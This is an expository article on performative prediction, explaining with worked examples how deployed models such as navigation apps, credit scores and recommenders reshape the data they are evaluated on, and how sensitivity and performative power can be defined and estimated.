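# Measuring how strongly a deployed AI system reshapes the population it is evaluated on

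## How a deployed model changes the data it is judged on

Performative prediction is prediction in which deploying the model changes the data the model is meant to predict. For example, a navigation app estimates how long each route will take and recommends the fastest. If enough drivers follow the recommendation, that route fills up and stops being the fastest. The estimate may have been correct at first, but it became wrong because drivers acted on it.

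Leonia, New Jersey, is about two and a half miles from the George Washington Bridge. The town's mayor said that about 4,000 cars used to enter at rush hour, but that in the age of apps such as Waze the number reached 12,000 when the bridge backed up, according to BTPM's *New Jersey Town Restricts Streets From Commuters To Stop Waze Traffic Nightmare* (2018). Leonia then closed 60 side streets to non-residents at peak times. The mayor's figures do not show how many of the extra 8,000 cars came because of the apps. Drivers who knew the area had cut through town for years whenever the bridge jammed, as CBS News' *Communities fight back against congestion-causing traffic apps* recounts, so some of them would have come anyway. Measuring the influence of any deployed system requires separating the behavior it caused from the behavior that would have happened without it.

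The word "performative" comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who used it for utterances that do something instead of describing something, such as "I apologize". The sociologist Donald MacKenzie applied the idea to finance. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (De Unánue and Sobrino, 2026) summarizes his best-known case, the Black-Scholes-Merton model of option prices, which "made itself true" by shaping how traders behaved.

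### The distribution map and performative risk

Machine learning normally treats the data as fixed. A developer chooses the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers written together as θ, so that the average error on those data is small. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, dropped the assumption of fixed data. In its place they put a distribution map: a rule D(θ) that gives the distribution of data arising after someone deploys a model with parameters θ. A model's performative risk is its expected loss on the distribution that it brings about itself:

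PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Here z is one data point, usually a person's features together with an outcome, and ℓ is the loss, which grows with the prediction error. The parameters appear twice in the formula because they determine both the predictions and the data used to test them.

When deployment changes the data, "the best model" can mean two different models. A performatively stable model is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all available models. A firm can check for stability by refitting the model to data it already holds and seeing whether anything fits better. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field, points out that the firm has no such check for optimality, because current data generally provide no information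 about how another model would perform once deployed.

The distribution map is a simplification because it assumes that the population settles after each deployment and that the same model always leads to the same data. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, note that traffic may settle within hours of a change in routing, while loan applicants may take years to work out how to respond to a new credit model.

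The map also leaves out everything else that changes data over time, such as recessions, seasons and new roads. Engineers call any change in data over time "drift". *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) separates performative drift, which a model's predictions cause, from intrinsic drift, which has other sources. Standard drift detectors raise an alarm in both cases without distinguishing between them. The paper proposes replacing the model's predictions for part of the incoming data with an arbitrary pattern, reversing the pattern at regular intervals, and checking whether the population follows the reversals. Intrinsic drift would not be expected to follow them. In simulations with no performative drift, the method still reported some in up to 20% of runs.

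### Retraining by hand

Suppose a firm publishes a forecast, θ, of the average price of some good. Sellers see the forecast and then charge an average price of 10 + εθ. Here ε is the sensitivity, which is how far the data move per unit of change in the model's parameter. The firm retrains by setting its next forecast equal to the average price it just observed.

| Round | Forecast when ε = 0.5 | Forecast when ε = 1.2 |
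|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 53.7 |

A stable forecast must satisfy θ = 10 + εθ, which gives θ = 10/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.5, the stable forecast is 20, and each round of retraining halves the distance to it. With ε = 1.2, the formula gives −50, and each round multiplies the distance from that point by 1.2, so the forecasts diverge. The threshold in this example is ε = 1. Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (curved upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount), retraining converges to a single stable model whenever the sensitivity is below a threshold that depends on the loss.

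When ε is negative, a higher forecast lowers the outcome, as when drivers avoid a road that is forecast to be busy. With ε = −0.5, the sequence is 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25, and it converges to 6.67, alternating above and below it.

At the stable point in this example, the forecast is exactly right, yet half of the price of 20 exists only because sellers responded to the forecast. An analyst who saw only the average prices of 10, 15 and 17.5 could explain them equally well by inflation, with ε equal to zero. To distinguish inflation from sellers' response to the forecast, someone has to publish a different forecast and watch what sellers do.

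A stable model does not always exist. Perdomo and colleagues give the case of an outcome that equals 1 when the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, like a road that jams whenever the app predicts it will be clear. Retraining then produces 1, 0, 1, 0 forever. Economists had already debated this possibility. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that public economic forecasts defeat themselves. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that some forecast will come true after publication as long as the outcome responds continuously to the forecast. The road example doesn't meet this condition because its outcome jumps from 1 to 0 when the forecast reaches one half.

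In the price example, the stable forecast is also the optimal one, because it matches the average exactly and the forecast does not affect how widely prices spread. In a second example from Perdomo and colleagues, the stable and optimal models differ. A coin comes in two types, X = 1 and X = −1. The model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, so the prediction changes the coin's bias. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable model predicts 75% heads for coins of type X = 1, and 75% come up heads. The optimal model predicts 83%, but only 77% come up heads. Its expected squared error is still lower, 0.183 against 0.188, because it makes the coin more biased, and a more biased coin is easier to predict.

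### What good accuracy can mean

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner turn this into a general decomposition. Let φ be the model now in use and θ a possible replacement, and write Risk(θ, D) for the expected loss of θ on data D. Then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The term before the brackets measures how well the new model fits the world as it is, and reducing it is what they call learning. The bracketed term measures how much the loss changes because the new model moves the data, which they call steering. In the coin example, switching from the stable to the optimal model makes the fit to current data worse by about 0.007 and gains about 0.011 from steering. A firm that reports only its final error rate reports the sum of the two, and nobody can recover the parts from it. (How far a firm could steer people is its performative power.)

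*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only patients with good predicted survival, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. In an illustration with made-up numbers, 60% of the slow-growth group and 50% of the fast-growth group survive six months when everyone is treated. Under the new policy, the fast-growth group goes untreated and its survival falls to 30%. The model now separates survivors from non-survivors better than before because the policy has harmed the patients with the worst predictions, and a team monitoring only this measure would record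 a success.

The same paper has a less intuitive result about calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% have the outcome. In the paper's simplified setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it to choose treatments is useless for those decisions. This is because the same kind of patient gets the same score in both periods, so if the score matches the true rate both times, the true rate has not changed.

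Poor accuracy is just as ambiguous. Some US school districts use early-warning systems that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate, so that staff can help them. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) observes that when the help works, the pupils graduate and the original predictions look wrong. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster can always find accurate predictions efficiently, no matter how the predictions influence the data, though such predictions are often undesirable. Accuracy after deployment, whether high or low, is therefore weak evidence about a model's influence.

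### Three routes of change

People may change the features a model uses. Loan applicants who learn that a bank's model uses payment patterns can change those patterns, and researchers call the resulting contest strategic classification. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a family that buys books because a model uses the number of books at home to predict success at school. The new feature values do not show whether the child's prospects have changed as well.

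The prediction may instead alter the outcome and leave the features alone. Kim and Perdomo call this outcome performativity. In their model a person with features x arrives from a fixed population, the system issues a prediction ŷ, and the outcome then occurs with probability p*(x, ŷ). A pupil's past test scores stay what they were, but the chance of graduating depends on whether the school was warned. Credit works in a similar way when a bank charges a higher interest rate to someone it considers risky and the higher payments make default more likely. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, which its publishers dated 2022,

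 treats the prediction as a partial mediator: some of the influence of a person's features on the outcome runs through the prediction, and the rest does not.

The mix of people using the system can also change. Suppose half of a lender's customers belong to a group that defaults at a rate of 2% and half to a group that defaults at 10%, so the overall rate is 6%. If a new model leads the lender to offer the riskier group worse terms, and that group shrinks to a fifth of customers, the overall rate drops to 3.6% although no individual borrower has become safer. A lender also sees repayment only from the people it lends to, a problem known as selective labels, so a change in whom it approves can change its records even if no one behaves differently.

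A study that follows a fixed set of people and holds their features constant can detect changes in outcomes, but it will miss changes in features and in who the system serves.

### Potential outcomes, randomisation and interference

Each of these effects compares what happened with what would have happened under a different system. In the statistical language of potential outcomes, each person has one outcome under the current system and another under an alternative. The effect on that person is the difference between the two, but nobody observes both. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats deploying a model as a causal intervention in this sense, and D(θ) describes the data that would result.

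If an investigator randomly assigns people to the two versions, the groups are alike on average and live through the same recessions and bridge closures. The difference between their average outcomes therefore estimates the average effect without including ordinary drift. The effect on any one person remains unknown, because that person's outcome under the other version is still missing.

This works only if one person's version of the system does not affect another person's outcome, an effect called interference. Suppose a jammed road takes 40 minutes, and an app diverts a random half of the drivers to a side road, after which both roads take 30 minutes. Everyone saves 10 minutes, but the two groups have the same travel time, so the measured effect is zero. Interference can also make an effect look larger than it is. If a school has a fixed number of tutoring hours and gives them to the pupils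 its model flags, the gap between flagged and unflagged pupils includes what the unflagged pupils lost.

Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, simulated traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome. They assigned a random share of cars to follow routes from commercial navigation services and let the rest find their own way. When every car followed a service, the number of road segments in use was 12 to 14% lower in Florence and 4 to 7% lower in Milan than when no car did. When only some cars followed a service, both groups shared the same roads, so the researchers warn that differences between the groups understate the effect.

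One solution is to switch a whole city at once. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) reports an experiment in which Google Maps alternated daily between its usual routing and a modified version in 10 US cities over six months. The modified version steered drivers away from roughly 100 congested road segments per city when a similar route was available. It changed the recommendations for under 2% of observed trips, and median speeds on the targeted segments rose by around 2%. Because all app users in a city received the same version on a given day, the comparison includes benefits to people who do not use the app. However, the experiment compares one modest change with the existing algorithm and does not estimate how navigation apps as a whole have affected traffic.

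Engineers call this alternation a switchback design, and it makes estimates less precise. The effects of one period can carry over into the next, which favours long periods. But *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (2021), which addresses the same problem in computer networks, explains that analysts typically treat each period as a single data point, however many users it contains, so longer periods mean a smaller sample.

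## Theory: two measures of strength and what they mean

The price example had one parameter, and one number described how far the data moved. A real model can have millions of parameters, and its data describe a whole population. Measuring the strength of its effect therefore requires a definition of distance between two models, two sets of data, or one person's behaviour under two systems. Sensitivity is the rate at which the data shift per unit of change in the model, while performative power is the amount by which a firm could move people with the options it has.

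### Sensitivity

Perdomo and colleagues measure movement in the data with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that data can be moved to turn one distribution into another. Suppose three loan applicants report incomes of $20,000, $30,000 and $40,000. After a new credit model goes live, they report $30,000, $40,000 and $50,000. The Wasserstein distance is $10,000 whether everyone added $10,000 or the first applicant added $30,000 and the others added nothing, because it depends only on the two sets of incomes and not on who reported which.

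A distribution map is ε-sensitive if, for every pair of models θ and θ′,

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

where W is the Wasserstein distance and ‖θ − θ′‖ is the straight-line distance between the two sets of parameters. The sensitivity is the smallest ε for which this holds. Researchers still use this definition, for example in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026).

Because the inequality must hold for every pair, ε describes the worst case. Comparing two deployments gives a lower bound on ε, but an untested pair might have a higher ratio. Kehrenberg and colleagues knew of no study that had collected a real distribution map by deploying a series of models.

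### The threshold for retraining

The sensitivity threshold for retraining depends on two properties of the loss. Let γ be the minimum curvature of the loss as the parameters change, so that a large γ means a sharply defined minimum. Let β be the most that the slope of the loss, taken with respect to the parameters, can change when a data point moves by one unit. In these terms, the convergence condition of Perdomo and colleagues is that the ratio

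ρ = εβ/γ

is below 1.

The proof follows two models that start a distance d apart. Their data differ by at most εd, so the slopes of their average losses differ by at most βεd. When the curvature is at least γ, the minima of those losses are at most βεd/γ apart, which is ρd. The two models are therefore at most ρd apart after one round of retraining. If one of them is the stable model, retraining leaves it unchanged, and each round multiplies the other's distance from it by at most ρ. Removing 99.9% of the original distance takes at most 10 rounds when ρ = 0.5 and up to 66 when ρ = 0.9.

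Perdomo and colleagues show that this condition cannot be relaxed in general, because for any β and γ, retraining can fail to converge once ε reaches γ/β. They also prove that every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit.

### Why raw sensitivity cannot rank systems

We return to the price forecast, with ε = 0.5 and a loss of half the squared error. Prices stay in dollars, but the firm can write its forecast in any unit.

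| Unit of the forecast | ε | β | γ | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cents | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.5 |
| Thousands of dollars | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.5 |

The sellers behave identically in all three rows, yet ε varies by a factor of 100,000. Multiplying every parameter by k divides ε by k, β by k and γ by k², so ρ stays the same. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) treats the value of ε as the strength of performative effects. That is reasonable when comparing how two populations respond to the same model in the same units, but ε can't show whether a credit score has stronger effects than a video recommender.

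The cancellation depends on how β is defined. In the original theorem, a single β limits both how fast the slope changes with the data and how fast it changes with the parameters. In the last row, the rate for the parameters is 1,000,000, which would make ρ equal to 500. The survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner defines β using only the rate for the data, which is enough for the proof. Even with this definition, ρ can change if different parameters are multiplied by different factors.

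ρ also does not measure influence on people, because the firm can change it without changing how anyone responds. Suppose ε = 1.2, so that retraining diverges, and the firm regularises its model by adding a penalty of half the squared forecast to the loss. This doubles γ and lowers ρ to 0.6. Retraining now converges to a forecast of 12.5, although sellers are as responsive as before and charge an average of 25, twice the forecast. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, warn that extra regularisation can eliminate the meaningful equilibria.

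The same paper proves that when ρ is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem that probably has no efficient algorithm. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid this difficulty by letting the firm randomise among several models. For the road that jams whenever the app predicts it will be clear, the firm can choose at random between forecasts just below and just above one half. The road then jams half the time, and no fixed forecast would have fitted those outcomes noticeably better. Their result holds however strongly people respond, so a value of ρ above 1 does not by itself mean that a feedback loop will run out of control.

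### Measuring the shift in other ways

Most people never see a model's parameters. Drivers, for example, respond to the recommended route, so two models that recommend the same routes should produce the same traffic however much their parameters differ. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a version of sensitivity that divides the shift in the data by the change in predictions. This version suits large neural networks better.

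*Nonlinear Performative Prediction* (Zhong, Liu and Liu, 2025) changes the other side of the inequality, replacing the Wasserstein distance with a gap in prediction error. The gap is the difference between a test model's error on the data that follow one deployment and the same model's error on the data that follow another. Retraining converges if εC is below 1, where C is the weight the user gives prediction error relative to regularisation. With finite samples, the guarantee requires 2εC to be below 1 and holds only with a certain probability.

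Prediction errors are easier to calculate than a distance between whole distributions. But the new ε is still a rate per unit of parameter change, so it has the same problem with units. It also doesn't measure shifts that don't change the errors. If a lender's applicants all moved to another town, and the models ignored where people live, the gap in error would be zero.

### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, start from the people affected and leave the model's parameters out of the definition:

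P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

The sum runs over every person u in the population, and the symbols mean the following:

- U is the population, and |U| is the number of people in it.
- z(u) is the outcome recorded for person u under the baseline, usually the current system.
- F is the action set, the alternative algorithms or settings that the investigator treats as available to the firm.
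- z_f(u) is the outcome the same person would have had if the firm had taken action f.
- dist is the distance between the two outcomes, such as the difference in minutes watched.
- E averages over chance variation in the outcomes.
- sup picks the action with the largest average change.

The investigator chooses the population, outcome, action set and distance, and each choice can change the result. On a video platform, the population could be viewers, with minutes spent on a certain genre as the outcome, or creators, with the length of their videos as the outcome. Adding an action to the action set F can raise the power P but never lower it, so a value of P means little unless F is also stated.

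P has the units of the distance, so an investigator can compare two platforms' power if both are measured in minutes per day, but not if one is measured in minutes and the other in dollars. P also depends on the size of the population. If a platform has a power of 6 minutes per day over its own users, and they make up a quarter of all adults, its power over all adults is at least 1.5 minutes per day.

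### Why group averages give a lower bound

Consider three ways in which a change to a recommender could affect daily viewing.

| What happens | Change in the average | Wasserstein distance | Average change per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone goes from 40 minutes to 46 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Everyone starts at 40; half go to 46 and half to 34 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Half watch 40 and half watch 46, and they swap | 0 | 0 | 6 |

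If this change is the only action in F, power is 6 minutes in every row. When half the viewers watch 6 minutes more and half watch 6 minutes less, the effects cancel in the average, but comparing the two distributions would still reveal them. When the two halves exchange viewing times, the distribution is also unchanged, although each person's viewing has changed by 6 minutes.

A randomised experiment can estimate the change in the average and, with enough people, the Wasserstein distance between the two groups. It cannot directly measure the average change per person, because each viewer gets only one of the two systems. For a numerical outcome, the change in the average (ignoring its sign) is never larger than the Wasserstein distance, which is never larger than the average change per person. Increases for some viewers can cancel decreases for others in the overall average, but splitting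 the sample can reveal some of these changes. For example, if the viewers who watch more are all under 30 and those who watch less are all older, separate averages for the two age groups will show both the increase and the decrease.

Experiments also fall short of P because they usually test only one or a few actions, while P is the maximum over all of F. A measured effect of 2 minutes therefore means that power is at least 2 minutes, apart from sampling error. This also assumes no interference, because an experiment on some users is used to estimate the effect of a change that reaches all of them. An experiment that finds no effect does not show that power is low, because a different action might have a large effect, or opposite effects might have cancelled out.

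### How power and sensitivity are related

Hardt and colleagues prove that if F contains every model the firm could deploy, then for any two of them

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ 2P

Moving each person from their current outcome to their new one turns the current distribution into D(θ). People move an average distance of at most P, so the smallest average distance that turns one distribution into the other is also at most P. The same holds for D(θ′). Going from D(θ) back to the current distribution and then to D(θ′) therefore requires an average distance of at most 2P.

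So if power is low, no choice of model can shift the distribution far. The converse is false, because in the swap the Wasserstein distance is zero but power is 6 minutes. A system could have zero sensitivity, and look stable to the engineers who retrain it, while changing what every user does.

### What a firm gains by steering

Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm that only learns, by fitting a model to data from some past deployment, has a performative risk at most 4·L·P higher than a firm that also steers and deploys the performatively optimal model. Here L is again the most that the loss can change per unit of movement in the data.

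Their proof uses the 2P bound twice. The learned model's loss can rise by at most 2LP between the old data and the data it produces. On the old data, the learned model is by construction at least as good as the optimal one. The optimal model's loss on the old data is at most 2LP above its loss on the data it would produce itself. Together, these steps show that the learned model's loss on the data it produces is at most 4LP above the optimal model's loss on the data that model would produce.

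The bound can be loose. In the coin example, suppose the firm runs the stable model and can choose any θ between it and the optimal one. Switching to the optimal model changes the result of about 1 flip in 60, so P is 1/60. Changing one result from heads to tails alters the squared error by at most 2/3, so L is 2/3. The bound is then about 0.044, while the actual gain from steering is about 0.004.

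Hardt and colleagues compare a firm without performative power to a price-taker, a seller too small to affect the market price. Such a firm has to accept the data as they are. A firm with high performative power may gain from steering the population, but the theorem does not show that it will gain or that it tries to.

The theorem is hard to apply to experimental results. To conclude that a firm has little to gain from steering, an investigator needs an upper limit on P that covers every model the firm could deploy, and features as well as outcomes. But experiments give lower limits, usually for one action and one outcome.

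### Strategic classification

Theorists can derive upper limits on power by assuming how people respond. Models of strategic classification usually assume that people know the firm's decision rule and change their features when the benefit exceeds the cost. Perdomo and colleagues treat such models as a special case of performative prediction. In their retraining simulation on credit data, the cost of changing a feature rises with the square of the change, and each person shifts the features they can alter by −εθ, so ε is larger when features are easier to change. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (2022) makes the same connection for strategic settings generally.

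Hardt and colleagues analyze power using a model of a firm that accepts or rejects each applicant. Suppose acceptance is worth 5 to an applicant, and raising a score costs 1 per point. If the firm accepts scores of 60 or more, applicants who start between 55 and 60 raise their scores to exactly 60. Reaching 60 from below 55 would cost more than acceptance is worth, so those applicants don't try, and applicants above 60 don't need to. They assume that raising a score does not make an applicant a better customer.

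Now let the firm be a monopoly whose service everyone wants, whatever rule it uses. No applicant will move more than 5 points from their original score, and this limits the firm's power to 10 points. The limit is 10 and not 5 because the firm could in principle require someone who has climbed 5 points to drop to 5 below where they started. In general,

P ≤ 2 × (largest ratio of distance to cost) × (surplus)

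where the surplus is the value of acceptance minus the value of the best outside option. If applicants have an alternative worth 3, the surplus is 2 and the limit falls to 4 points. If the alternative is worth 5, even a monopoly has no power over them.

A single threshold moves only some applicants. If the firm raises its threshold from 60 to 65, applicants who start between 60 and 62.5 must climb at least 2.5 points, so if a tenth of applicants are in that range, power is at least 0.25 points. Applicants who start at 30 or 90 do nothing. A firm that can set a separate rule for each person can move every applicant as far as that person is willing to go. Hardt and colleagues prove that full personalisation maximises power, and the maximum in this example is at least 5 points.

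The model also shows who pays for steering. Suppose 60 is the threshold that best separates good applicants from bad ones when nobody adapts. A firm that anticipates the response sets the threshold at 65, and the applicants who started at 60 or above are again the ones who get in. The firm's error rate is the same as if nobody had adapted, but an applicant who started at 60 has spent 5 to obtain something worth 5. (Power is not the same as harm, and showing harm takes further argument.)

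These results depend on people being fully informed and perfectly rational. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that firms usually keep their models private, so users see only predictions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that this model of people's behaviour predicts abrupt jumps that often do not match reality, and that stable models can cease to exist if even a small share of people do not act strategically.

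### Two competing firms

When two firms compete for the same applicants, Hardt and colleagues prove that each can have zero performative power. The result needs strong assumptions:

- Applicants differ in a single feature, and each firm accepts everyone above a threshold.
- The two services are perfect substitutes, and applicants always go to the firm that leaves them better off. If the thresholds are equal, they choose at random.
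- A firm gains a fixed amount from each good applicant it accepts and loses the same amount on each bad one. The chance that an applicant is good rises steadily with the feature.
- The action set contains only thresholds at which the firm does not lose money.
- The market is at a symmetric Nash equilibrium: both firms use the same threshold, and neither could do better by changing it alone.

Under these conditions, the firms undercut each other until half the applicants they accept are good and neither makes a profit. Suppose this happens at a threshold of 60. If one firm raises its threshold, all its applicants go to the rival, whose threshold is still 60, so their scores stay the same. If the firm lowers its threshold, it attracts everyone and loses money, so the action set excludes that option. No permitted action changes anyone's features, so P is zero. This resembles Bertrand competition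 in economics, in which two sellers of identical goods are enough to drive the price down to cost.

The result depends on considering only thresholds that don't lose money. A firm willing to take a loss could lower its threshold to 57, and people who had climbed to 60 would stop at 57 or return to their original scores. An investigator who includes loss-making promotions in the action set would therefore find positive power in the same market.

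Free switching matters just as much. Hardt and colleagues also analyse a market in which each user picks one of C firms at random, whatever rules the firms use. Each firm then has at most 1/C of a monopoly's power, so with two firms the limit is half. Users of real platforms can switch, but often with difficulty, so most markets fall somewhere between this model and one with free switching.

Firms that each have low power can also have substantial power together. If both firms in the first market raised their thresholds from 60 to 63, applicants would have no other firm to apply to, and many would have to raise their scores to 63.

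## Statistical methods: what data are needed to estimate the effect

Sensitivity and performative power both compare people's behaviour under one system with their behaviour under another. A firm's records usually cover only the system it deployed, and collecting more of them may not help to estimate either quantity.

### The identification problem

Suppose a lender predicts an applicant's chance of default as 0.2x, where x is the applicant's debt divided by annual income. Someone who owes half a year's income gets a prediction of 10%. The lender later finds that applicants default at a rate of 0.3x, which is 15% for this person. The difference has at least two possible explanations.

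| Explanation | Default rate | At x = 0.5, current model (0.2x) | At x = 0.5, new model (0.4x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions have no effect | 0.3x | 15% | 15% |
| Predictions raise defaults | 0.2x plus half the prediction | 15% | 20% |

In the second row, the lender charges more to applicants it considers risky, and the higher payments push some of them into default. Both explanations match every record the lender has, and records from a million more applicants would not show which is right, because the explanations differ only in what would happen under a different model.

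Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the distribution of the observed data determines it uniquely. The effect of the lender's predictions is not identifiable, because all applicants with the same x received the same prediction. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* proves that the effect is in general not identifiable when a deterministic model made the predictions, even if the firm has stored them all.

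Let α be the amount the outcome moves per unit of prediction, which is 0.5 in the second row. The same paper shows that if a forecaster ignores the problem and keeps using a forecast fitted to the old data, the expected squared error rises when the lender switches models. The increase is α² times the average squared difference between the two models' predictions. A lender that had switched could calculate α from the extra error, but only if nothing else had changed between the two periods.

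One approach is to deploy many models and record the data that follow each one. Kehrenberg and colleagues knew of no study that had done this with real deployments, and they describe three drawbacks. The records would cover only the models that had been deployed. They would also be tied to the meaning of those models' parameters, so a researcher could not reuse them for a model of a different design. Collecting them could be very expensive or unethical.

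### Randomising the predictions

If the lender adds random noise to its predictions, applicants with the same x receive different predictions, and any systematic difference in their default rates is caused by those predictions. Some systems already contain such noise to protect privacy or treat individuals fairly. An analyst can then train a second model to estimate the outcome from a person's features and the prediction they received. The analyst can use this second model to forecast outcomes under an undeployed model by giving it that model's predictions. This method requires enough noise to cover the predictions the new model would make. It also requires a record of the predictions people received, which *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* says standard data collection should include.

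The paper identifies two situations in which noise is unnecessary. One is when the model that made the predictions is much more complex than the direct relationship between features and outcomes. If default risk would otherwise rise smoothly with debt, but the model's predictions fluctuate and defaults fluctuate with them, the predictions are probably affecting defaults. The other is when the model has only a few possible outputs, such as "approve" and "refuse", so the prediction jumps where the features change gradually. Both arguments depend on assumptions about the shape of the direct relationship, which the analyst cannot observe separately.

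Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, go further and replace the predictions with coin tosses. Their test, called OPAB (Outcome Performativity A/B Detection), applies to yes-or-no predictions and yes-or-no outcomes:

1. For each person, toss a fair coin and issue a prediction of 0 or 1 accordingly, whatever the person's features.
2. Wait for the outcome and record it.
3. Count the people with each outcome in each of the two groups.
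4. Run a chi-squared test, which measures how far these counts are from what one would expect if both groups had the same outcome rate.
5. If the p-value is 0.05 or less, conclude that the predictions affect the outcomes.

A firm can run the test before it has a model, while it is still collecting training data, but the people in it receive arbitrary predictions. This may be acceptable for predictions that determine where a shirt appears on a web page, but it is much harder to defend for those that determine who gets a loan or palliative care. The number of people the test needs is therefore an ethical question as well as a practical one.

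### How many people a test needs

Gower-Winter and Krempl give a formula for the size of each group:

N = 3.841 × (2s − s²) / (2d²)

Here s is the sum of the two groups' outcome rates, d is the difference between them, and 3.841 is the chi-squared value for a p-value of 0.05. If 20% of one group and 25% of the other have the outcome, then s = 0.45 and d = 0.05, so N = 3.841 × 0.6975 / 0.005, or about 536.

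We can check this with the counts. In two groups of 536 people, on average about 107 in one group and 134 in the other have the outcome. If the groups had the same rate, we would expect 120.6 in each. Each of the four cells (people with and without the outcome in each group) therefore differs from its expected count by 13.4. Squaring this difference, dividing it by each cell's expected count, and adding the four results gives 3.84.

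The formula sets the chi-squared value of the average table exactly at the cut-off, so a real sample will fall below the cut-off about half the time. With a group of 536, the chance of detecting the effect is therefore only about 50%. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance (called 80% power, a term unrelated to performative power), which takes roughly twice as many people.

| Outcome rates | People per group for even odds | People per group for an 80% chance |
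|---|---|---|
| 20% and 40% | 40 | 82 |
| 20% and 25% | 536 | 1,100 |
| 20% and 21% | 12,500 | 25,600 |

Small effects are often impractical to detect. With 1,000 people per group and an outcome rate of 20% in one group, the rate in the other has to reach about 23.6% for a test to have an even chance of detecting the difference. Gower-Winter and Krempl call effects too small for the available sample "regions of indistinguishability". They suggest that if an effect is this subtle, and further testing would be too costly or unethical, it may be inappropriate to deploy a model unless some other method can detect the effect. A one-percentage-point rise in the death rate would be both serious and hard to detect, though other subtle effects may be harmless.

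The test compares only the two overall rates, so it misses effects that cancel out. The method also assumes that someone waits for outcomes to occur, which may take years for a loan, and records them correctly.

Gower-Winter and Krempl tried the test on real data from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion retailer that had placed some recommended items at random positions on its page. They treated the position (left or right) as the prediction and a click as the outcome. The test detected an effect of position in the men's data (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The effect in the men's data was negligible, with a correlation of 0.004 between position and clicks, and the test detected it in only 52% of repeated samples of 100,000.

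Clicks were rare, which made detection harder. When the researchers discarded most of the records without clicks, so that clicks and non-clicks were equally common, the detection rate for samples of 1,000 from the men's data rose from 5% to 23%. A retailer would still have to observe as many customers, because it must collect all the non-clicks before discarding them. The example also doesn't closely match the theory's definition of outcome performativity, because a shirt's position on a page is not a prediction about the customer.

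### Assuming a form for the response

A firm that randomises its predictions can estimate the effect of the predictions that people received. To learn about models it hasn't tried, it can assume that the population's response follows a certain pattern and fit that pattern to data. Lin and Zrnic (2023) study a general version of this approach in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*. The firm deploys a varied set of randomly chosen models and records the resulting data. It then selects, from a family of candidate distribution maps, the one that best fits the data. Finally, without collecting more data, it calculates which model would have the lowest performative risk if that map were correct.

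One of their families describes a self-fulfilling prophecy. A share β of people get whatever outcome the model predicts, and the predictions do not affect anyone else. β therefore measures the strength of the effect, from 0, where predictions affect no one, to 1, where everyone gets the predicted outcome.

The drawback is that the true map may not belong to the family. Lin and Zrnic illustrate this with a coin whose chance of heads depends on a published forecast θ. Suppose the true chance is 0.5 + 0.2θ + 0.1θ², but the firm assumes a straight line, 0.5 + βθ. It tries forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 1 and fits β to the results. With unlimited data, the fitted β is 0.275, which implies that the best forecast is 0.81. The best forecast is actually 1, which would give an expected squared error of 0.200 instead of the firm's 0.205. More coin flips will not reveal the mistake unless the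 firm checks whether a straight line fits.

The estimate of β also depends on which forecasts the firm tries. If it had tried only forecasts between 0 and 0.5, the estimate would have been about 0.24, because the true curve is flatter there. Two investigators could therefore report different strengths for the same coin even if both calculate correctly.

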